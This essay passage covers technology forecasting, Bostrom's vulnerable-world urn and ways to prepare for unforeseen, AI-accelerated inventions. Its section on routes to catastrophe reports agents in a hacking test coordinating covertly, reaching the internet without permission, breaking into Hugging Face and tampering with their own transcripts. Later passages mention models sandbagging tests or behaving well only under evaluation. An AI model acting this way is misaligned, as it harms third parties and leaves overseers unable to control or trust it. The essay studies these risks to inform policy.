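A forecaster with a high hit rate can still miss many important technologies. Suppose that in 1990 she lists 20 technologies for 2020, and 15 of them arrive, giving her a hit rate of 75%. If 60 important technologies arrive in those thirty years, including her 15, she has foreseen only 25% of them and missed 45. A cautious colleague who listed five, all of which arrived, has a perfect hit rate but foresaw only about 8% of the 60.

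Now suppose that AI systems help produce 600 important technologies in a later period of the same length. If the forecaster again lists 20 and gets 15 right, her hit rate is still 75%, but the share of important technologies she foresaw falls to 2.5%. The claim that people will foresee less of what AI systems produce is about this share, which a study of hit rates would not measure.

None of the three scored records measures the second figure. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study, since a country that fails to foresee an enemy's weapon may suffer as much as one that prepares for a weapon that never arrives. The figure would be hard to measure because there is no agreed list of important technologies, and a smartphone could count as one technology or dozens. Historians could still list major inventions without looking at old forecasts, and then search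 the forecasts for each one.

Such a search would find some misses. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko gives the example of wireless telephony, whose success surprised even some of its inventors and promoters. They knew about the device but underestimated its use. A technology based on an undiscovered fact is even harder to foresee, because forecasters cannot list it as a possibility.

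### Can anyone predict future knowledge?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that some surprises are unavoidable. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he opposed the idea that history follows laws that let people predict its course. The core of his argument has three steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
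3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second step depends on what it means to predict knowledge. If someone could fully describe next year's discovery today and show that it was correct, the discovery would already have been made. Another philosopher, Alasdair MacIntyre, illustrated this in *After Virtue* (1981) with a conversation in the Stone Age. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody will invent it later.

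Popper's argument is convincing about complete predictions, but it leaves room for partial ones. A person in the Stone Age could have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. That predicts the invention's purpose but not its design. People can also predict that a discovery will come without knowing its content. Many mathematicians expected a proof of Fermat's last theorem, a 17th-century claim about whole numbers, long before Andrew Wiles found one in the 1990s. Popper accepted that economists could predict what will happen under given conditions.

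The argument also applies only to predictions by those who don't yet have the knowledge. He claimed that no predictor, human or machine, can use scientific methods to work out its own future results in advance. But one predictor may already know what another will learn later, as a teacher often does. An AI system ahead of people in some field might therefore predict their next discoveries quite well, even though they could not predict the system's.

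Popper's reasoning shows that people can't foresee the parts of the future that depend on knowledge nobody has yet. That was as true for Kahn and Wiener as it is for forecasters today, so the reasoning doesn't show by itself that foresight will get worse. But if AI speeds up discovery, more of what happens in the next ten years will depend on such knowledge.

### What can known physics show in advance?

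K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed a way to study future technology without predicting discoveries, which he called exploratory engineering. An engineer uses only known physical laws to design a device that nobody can build yet and to calculate whether it would work. The design includes wide safety margins because nobody can test it. This method can show that a device is possible, but it doesn't predict who will build it or when.

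Spaceflight is a good early example. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for how fast a rocket can go:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the gain in speed, vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass of the rocket with its fuel and m₁ is its mass once the fuel is gone. Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. The rocket's starting mass must be e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, times its final mass, so roughly 88% of it has to be fuel and oxygen. That is difficult but possible, and engineers can make it easier by dropping empty tanks on the way up.

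More than fifty years before the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, a careful reader of Tsiolkovsky could have known that reaching orbit was possible. But nobody could have learned from his rocket equation when it would happen, or that drivers would one day use satellites to find their way through cities.

Exploratory engineering gives a lower bound on future technology. If a design would work, the best possible technology is at least as good as that design. Better designs may exist, including some that use undiscovered physical effects, a case Arbital calls strong cognitive uncontainability. The method can therefore identify only some of the technologies that could exist.

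Physical laws also set upper limits, but these apply only to kinds of machine that people have thought of. An engine that takes in steam at 600°C and gives off waste heat at 30°C can turn at most about 65% of the heat into work, whatever its design. A fuel cell makes electricity directly from a chemical reaction, so this limit does not apply to it. Someone who knew only about heat engines might have mistaken their limit for a limit on all ways of getting power from fuel.

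Drexler's own designs show how hard it can be to apply the method far from existing practice. His book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes machines a few millionths of a millimetre across that would build products by guiding individual molecules into place. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that no such machine could control atoms precisely enough. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies accepted that people could do the calculations, but said nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate such systems would eventually be. Tsiolkovsky's equation needed only the mechanics of moving bodies, which physicists had understood for two centuries, whereas Drexler had to estimate the behaviour of chemical reactions that nobody had ever carried out.

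### What does faster progress do to foresight?

If technology advances faster, forecasts become outdated sooner. Suppose forecasts stay useful over the amount of progress that ordinarily takes 20 years. Their useful period is then 20 years divided by the speed-up. For medicine, where an earlier example gave a speed-up of only 1.4, forecasts would still be useful for about 14 years. If progress were ten times faster, a century of progress would take a decade, and forecasts made at the start would be useful for only the first two years.

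Two years is too short for many kinds of planning. Kott and Perconti say a major weapons programme now takes about two decades from first concept to first use, which is why armies want such long forecasts. If invention sped up tenfold, a forecast made at the start of a programme would be out of date before engineers had finished the design, unless the programme became faster too.

The calculation assumes that errors grow with the amount of technological change. Predictions about the more distant future do seem to fail more often. Karnofsky cites two studies of predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. Those for 2009 came true about as often as they failed, while those for 2019 failed almost three times as often as they came true. Kurzweil expected progress to accelerate, so his errors also show that forecasters can assume too much acceleration as well as too little.

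The accuracy of forecasts also depends on how steadily a technology changes, as well as how much. Computing changed more than almost any other technology after 1967, but Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were best there because it followed a steady trend. If AI speeds up a field smoothly, forecasters may be able to follow the new trend and see more than two years ahead. But even two years may be too optimistic if AI brings devices that don't fit any existing trend. Faster progress also lets forecasters correct their methods more often, because they find out sooner whether they were right.

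### How good are forecasts of AI itself?

The pace of invention depends partly on how fast AI improves, which forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated. Muehlhauser (2016) studied old AI forecasts and found that forecasters were most optimistic between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Good guessed in 1962 that his intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he expected the first ultraintelligent machine around 1994.

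Muehlhauser also found that many experts of the time were more cautious than these famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50.

More recent forecasters have tended to underestimate AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave on average about a 9% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments, gave about 2%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal score.

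The institute now surveys a panel of AI experts regularly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. In another 2026 report, the institute said AI systems' recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

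This does not show that 2050 is too late, because an AI system can improve quickly on tests and still be unable to do every part of an architect's or a lawyer's job. The definition requires it to do nearly all such jobs better than most professionals. No simple rule can correct AI forecasts either, because the errors of the 1960s and the 2020s went in opposite directions.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about AI's future are really about how to read history. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". They see the two camps as divided by three questions: whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and what path technology follows in the long run. Technical knowledge of current AI systems settles none of these questions.

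In 1904 the historian Henry Adams saw that coal production kept doubling and concluded that all technology accelerates according to a law. A few years later he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil argues more carefully that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but a new one takes over and continues the overall rise. A sceptic can accept all these curves and still reply that nothing guarantees the next technology will arrive to continue the rise.

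Fisher and Severini's account fits several disagreements about invention. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades because electricity did, while others compare AI to the rise of cities, so they are using different parts of the past as a guide. Wise found that technical experts predicted little better than anyone else, which also supports Fisher and Severini's call to broaden who counts as an expert on AI's future.

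They go too far if they mean that evidence cannot settle such disputes. Experiments can show whether an AI system can design a new chemical reaction and how many hours of human help it needs. Since their paper appeared in January 2025, AI systems have helped to answer the first question and have far exceeded most forecasts in mathematics. History matters more for questions that no experiment can answer yet, such as whether rapid progress will last for decades and spread to fields where testing is slow.

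## Why could unforeseen technology be catastrophic, and how can one prepare for it?

A new technology is most dangerous when it arrives before people have rules, tests or defences for it, and people cannot write rules for a device they haven't imagined. But some precautions don't require predicting the invention, because they apply to how people make and test things or how fast they proceed.

### Three routes to catastrophe

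Most obviously, people could use a new technology to cause destruction deliberately. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, so somebody could build them quickly and in secret. A new technology can also give people a reason to use weapons they already have. Nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines because an enemy that cannot find them all cannot strike first without suffering retaliation. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines a technology that makes these submarines easy to track. It would injure nobody by itself, but it would give each side a reason to attack first.

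A useful technology can also have a harmful side effect that nobody foresaw, as CFCs did. Even experts who check their own design can miss one. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to produce an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, because they assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would react. Both reacted, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

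Some side effects appear only when a technology is used on a very large scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if fusion power stations produced half as much power as the sunlight that falls on the Earth, the heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. People now use about 0.01% as much energy as sunlight brings, so energy use would have to grow 5,000-fold to reach that level. That is a remote prospect unless robots start building the factories that make more robots.

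The third route is a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. A capable system might reach those goals in ways its overseers had not thought to guard against. In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests, which each agent was supposed to work on in isolation. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work.

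The agents used ordinary hacking and did limited harm. A system that also invented new technology could be much harder to stop, because its overseers might read its plan and not realise it was a plan.

These routes call for different remedies. Publishing a warning usually helps prevent a side effect, because most people want to avoid it. But a warning can also make deliberate destruction easier, because it informs people who want to cause harm.

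### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones do some harm. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not pulled out a black ball so far, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than care. They cannot put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology.

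Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept such a secret for long. To persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. Once it was out, a few people would have built and used a bomb out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what happened.

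Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing attacks and at cooperating. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

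He does not put a number on the risk of each draw. A simple calculation shows why even a small one matters. If each important invention has a chance p of causing disaster, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in n inventions is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1%, this comes to 9.5% for 100 inventions and 63% for 1,000.

The figure of 0.1% is only an illustration. History is some evidence against much higher values. At 1% per invention, the chance of getting through 1,000 inventions safely would have been about 1 in 23,000. At 0.1%, it would have been 37%, so a safe past does not rule that figure out.

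The calculation also treats p as known. Suppose instead that either every invention carries a 0.2% risk or the urn contains no black balls, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. The average risk per invention is still 0.1%, but the chance of disaster in 1,000 inventions falls from 63% to 43%.

### What does speed change?

Speed alone does not change the risk per invention, so a thousand inventions carry the same total risk whether they take a century or a decade. In this example, the faster pace raises the risk per year from about 1% to 9.5%, but the benefits also arrive ten times faster.

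Faster invention gives people less time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours if history had run ten times faster. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. If shorter warning raised the risk of catastrophe per invention from 0.1% to 0.2%, the chance of at least one catastrophe from 1,000 inventions would rise from 63% to 86%.

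The simple urn model also leaves out the protective inventions that the urn would contain. One of them might halve the risk of every later invention. If it arrives after the first 500 of 1,000 inventions, the total risk falls from 63% to 53%. If it arrives after the first 100, the total falls to 42%. Faster invention could therefore make the world safer if the protections come early enough and people use them.

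### Why attack may speed up more than defence

Protections often take longer to deploy than the threats they counter, as Chan and colleagues illustrate with viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by copying itself, whereas people must manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. AI can speed up those steps less than design, and the same is true of much of the physical work that limits acceleration in general.

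For example, attackers might need five years to design a virus, while defenders need one year to design a vaccine and another to make and deliver it. If AI makes all design work ten times faster, the attackers need six months and the defenders need more than thirteen months. Defenders would respond to each outbreak sooner, but attackers could design ten times as many viruses in the same period.

This example overstates the attackers' advantage because it leaves out their physical work. They would have to produce the virus and test whether it behaves as designed, which takes equipment and practical skill. Still, they would have to succeed only once, while defenders have to reach most of the population.

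The balance between attack and defence varies by technology. Chan and colleagues think defence could keep pace with attack in computer security, because both sides work mainly in software. But an organisation may still take months to install a fix that an AI system wrote in an hour. Drones currently favour the attacker, because a swarm is much cheaper to build and operate than to stop. Bostrom thinks there may be no technology that can protect against nuclear weapons.

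### Why lists of known dangers are not enough

Many safeguards rely on lists of known dangers. Governments list chemicals that companies may not export freely, and many firms that make DNA to order compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms. Lists are easy to use and enforce because anyone can check whether an item is on one. But they fail when something new does the same harm without closely resembling anything listed. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that screening software for DNA orders could miss some dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned, although updates fixed much of the problem.

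AI companies also use lists in their policies for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. If a model reaches the "High" or "Critical" level in one of these areas, OpenAI is supposed to respond with safeguards.

OpenAI puts other possible sources of severe harm in "Research Categories", for which it is still developing tests. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, these include AI systems that copy themselves, deliberately do badly on tests or undermine safeguards, as well as nuclear and radiological risks.

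The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A danger that nobody has imagined cannot meet the first two criteria, however severe it is. This gap is awkward because OpenAI wrote in the same update that "we are on the cusp of systems that can do new science", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

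Anthropic writes that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is "not designed to be comprehensive" and concentrates on the catastrophic risks the company considers most important. The policy's thresholds cover, among other things, new chemical or biological weapons and AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Since February 2026 the policy has also required Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the company's deployed models. An April update clarified that Anthropic may pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy does not require it.

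OpenAI therefore has a formal category for dangers that it only partly understands, but it does not track them until it can measure them. Anthropic leaves more to its own judgement, which it can apply faster to an unexpected danger, but this approach is harder for outsiders to enforce because the company can choose whether to pause. Neither company commits to particular safeguards against a danger that it has not named.

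Even named dangers can be hard to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post criticizing the 2025 version, says that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do if a model reached the Critical level.

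*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework by August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra came close to the Critical level in hacking. The company also introduced closer monitoring, which adds about 20% to its computing needs. That summer's events show that a company can respond to something it did not plan for, but mostly after it has happened.

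The categories for AI research are the part of both policies that helps most against unforeseen technology. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research dramatically, the companies have a reason to strengthen their safeguards without having to guess what the systems will invent.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gives the example of a British royal commission early in the 20th century, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

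Several kinds of preparation avoid part of the dilemma because they need little early knowledge or preserve some power to act later. The table compares five of them.

| Preparation | What people have to know first | When it loses its power |
|---|---|---|
| Checks where people make things | Which equipment or materials a dangerous product would need | When almost anyone can make the product, or it spreads by itself |
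| Tests of what a design does | Which kinds of effect to look for | When the product is already in wide use |
| Protective technology | The broad type of threat, such as a disease that spreads through the air | When a threat gets round the protection |
| Reports on the automation of AI research | How to measure automation | When research moves faster than governments can react |
| A slower pace | Which activity to slow down | When a competitor who has not agreed takes the lead |

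### Checks where people make things

A design for a virus or a bomb cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Inspectors who check at the point of manufacture do not have to predict the design, and they can use whatever people have learned about it by then. Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that such checks can work. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had them, partly because of treaties and partly because so few organisations could produce the material needed to build them.

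Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA for everyone else, so that laboratories do not need their own machines. These companies can ask who the customer is and where the order is going, which helps even when the sequence is not on a list of known dangers.

The approach fails if the ingredients are widely available, like the glass, metal and batteries in Bostrom's example. It also does nothing about harmful software, which needs no factory. And it may weaken when people need it most. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid progress to make gene synthesis cheaper and more flexible, and if laboratories can then buy their own small machines, fewer orders will pass through the companies that check them.

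If anyone could build a weapon of mass destruction at home, Bostrom thinks that only extremely effective policing could prevent disaster. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. He says very little about the drawbacks, which he considers well known, but a government could also use such a system to crush all opposition.

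A reader's comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that Bostrom's claim is conditional. He says mass surveillance would be necessary if a sufficiently deadly biological technology became available, which is different from recommending it now. Even then, surveillance would have a practical weakness against unforeseen technology, because software cannot easily recognise preparations for an attack if nobody knows what they look like.

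### Tests of what a design does

People can often check that a design works without understanding it. They can look for harm in a similar way, but they have to decide what to measure. Some questions apply to almost any invention, such as whether it can copy itself, how long it stays in the air or water, and whether people could remove it if something went wrong. A product that spreads, lasts and cannot be recalled deserves long, small-scale trials, even if nobody can say what the danger is.

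Such questions would have given some warning about CFCs. Chemists could have found out that these gases survive in the air for decades without knowing that they damage the ozone layer. That alone would not have justified a ban, but it would have been a good reason to study where the gases end up before factories released millions of tonnes of them.

A few inventions could cause a catastrophe the first time they are tested. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. People have to rely on calculation before they test such an invention, but calculations can be wrong, as the scientists behind Castle Bravo found. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in that calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

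AI systems need their own tests, and where those tests run matters as much as the questions in them. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside computers, for some tests of AI systems that do AI research. An air-gapped network would have made the break-in at Hugging Face much harder. It would not help against a system that behaves well during tests and differently afterwards, a possibility that MacAskill and Moorhouse take seriously.

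### Protective technology first

Differential technological development, a principle Bostrom proposed in 2002, means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It can help even if people will eventually invent everything possible, because they are safer if the protection comes before the threat.

The principle makes no sense in the original version of the urn, where the colour of every ball is a complete surprise. Bostrom therefore suggests that the balls might have different textures that give some clue to their colour, and that strings might connect some of them, so that pulling out one brings others with it. In practice, people need to foresee roughly what an area of research leads to, but not the particular invention. For example, Bostrom advises against research on enriching uranium with lasers. Cheaper enrichment would slightly lower the price of nuclear energy,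 but also remove an important obstacle to making bombs.

The best protections work against many threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend far-ultraviolet lamps, which can kill germs in indoor air, along with stocks of good protective clothing and systems for detecting new diseases. The lamps do not have to be tailored to a particular virus, so they could work against one that nobody has designed yet. People can also install them before an outbreak, which avoids part of the delay that comes with vaccines.

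Chan and colleagues mention that governments can encourage such work with prizes, tax incentives, access to computing power and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if somebody develops it. They also recommend funding better medical defences against biological threats that AI has made possible.

It can be hard to tell which technologies are protective. A country with a reliable missile defence, for example, could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that rivals might attack first if they expected to lose their ability to retaliate. Bostrom accepts that if destruction remains much easier than defence, developing protective technologies first only delays the danger.

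### Reports on AI research

Chan and colleagues propose that companies send reports to governments and independent auditors. From these reports, governments could at least find out when invention is about to speed up. The reports would measure automation and describe how companies supervise the AI systems involved, where those systems influence important decisions, and any incidents. The researchers think current laws either do not adequately cover AI that companies use internally or do not specify what to report.

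Auditors could also work inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors do at nuclear power stations. Some companies already publish figures voluntarily, so a common standard would mainly make the figures complete and comparable.

Reports have little value unless somebody acts on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as when AI has automated half of machine-learning researchers' work. Without an agreed trigger point, each step might look too small to justify a response.

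That point may not be far away. Chan and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The proposed trigger uses a different measure, and this figure comes from a single company. But the increase took five months, less time than most legislatures need to pass a law, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare emergency plans in advance.

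### Slowing down

Slowing AI research is the most general precaution, since it gives people more time whatever the danger turns out to be. In the urn analogy, however, delay lowers the total risk only if people use the time to develop protections, study side effects or reach agreements.

Chan and colleagues suggest several ways for governments to control the pace. They could limit how much AI systems may improve within a given period, or allow companies to continue only if they have adequate safety measures. They could also prepare ways to pause particular kinds of work in data centres. To make an international agreement credible, countries would need ways to check that others were complying. The researchers warn that a badly designed system could let a government hold back every company except the one it favours.

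MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three other ways to make the fastest period less extreme:

- A country or group of allies could build up a large lead and then use it to go more slowly. Rivals might accept this if the leader could credibly promise to share the benefits.
- Governments could introduce rules that make sense anyway, such as compulsory safety tests before release. These would slow progress somewhat as a side effect.
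- Developers could improve AI software faster now, which would leave less room for sudden improvement later.

The last idea is the hardest to accept because it means giving up preparation time now to make the later acceleration gentler. If the later acceleration turns out to be just as steep, that time is lost for nothing. Whether it does depends on how much AI software can still improve, which nobody knows.

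Companies can also slow down on their own. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the break-in at Hugging Face and Astra's hacking ability as reasons for its urgent work on safeguards. The following month it said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement of AI "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. OpenAI also asked for international standards, which would weaken a company's main reason not to slow down, the fear that a competitor will overtake it.

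### Could people leave the problem to AI?

One view is that developers should concentrate on making AI safe and let it deal with everything else, because AI systems much more capable than people may also be better at finding dangers and designing protections. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. For example, they see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now, because it will probably arrive late in a technology explosion, when people would have excellent AI advice.

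But they think some dangers, such as new bioweapons and other highly destructive technologies, could come before that advice is good enough. Other preparations take a long time however clever the adviser is. Countries can need years to negotiate a treaty, and officials who have never used AI advice may be slow to trust it in an emergency. The argument for waiting is therefore stronger for technical problems that arise late than for institutions that people have to build themselves.

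### Is general resilience enough?

Another objection is that people should not prepare specifically for unforeseen technology. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies waste a great deal when they try to prevent every imaginable danger, because most of those dangers never arrive. He thought it was often better to build resilience, the ability to cope with harm and recover from it. Good hospitals, food reserves and spare electricity capacity help in almost any disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, also favour resilience over drastic restrictions.

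Supporters of this view can add that the worst dangers are usually foreseeable. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and Szilard thought of the chain reaction twelve years before the first bomb. In 2024, scientists publicly warned against making mirror bacteria, before anyone could do so. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, and immune systems might hardly recognise them. If most of the danger comes from foreseeable technologies, it makes sense to focus most of the effort on them.

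Economic growth may help too. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that societies invest more in safety as they become richer. If AI makes people much wealthier before it produces anything catastrophic, they may also become more careful.

The argument about foreseeable dangers is a persuasive guide to where to start, but it is hard to test as a claim about all dangers. People can list only threats somebody has thought of, so the list will always make danger look foreseeable. Forecasters' hit rates have the same flaw. The record also comes from a time when people did all the inventing, and the share of unforeseen threats could rise if AI systems take over much of that work.

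Resilience is also limited, because it works best against disasters that leave enough people and time to recover and learn, such as floods or ordinary epidemics. A black-ball technology would by definition be too destructive for that, and a rapid series of smaller disasters could use up a society's reserves faster than it could rebuild them.

The two sides would support many of the same measures. Clean indoor air and early detection of disease help against ordinary influenza as well as an engineered virus, so they would be worth having even if no black ball exists. The two sides disagree mainly about measures with few everyday benefits, above all slowing AI research. People who think unforeseen dangers are rare will think the risk doesn't justify delaying medicines by years, while those who take Bostrom's urn seriously may consider the delay a small sacrifice for the added safety.
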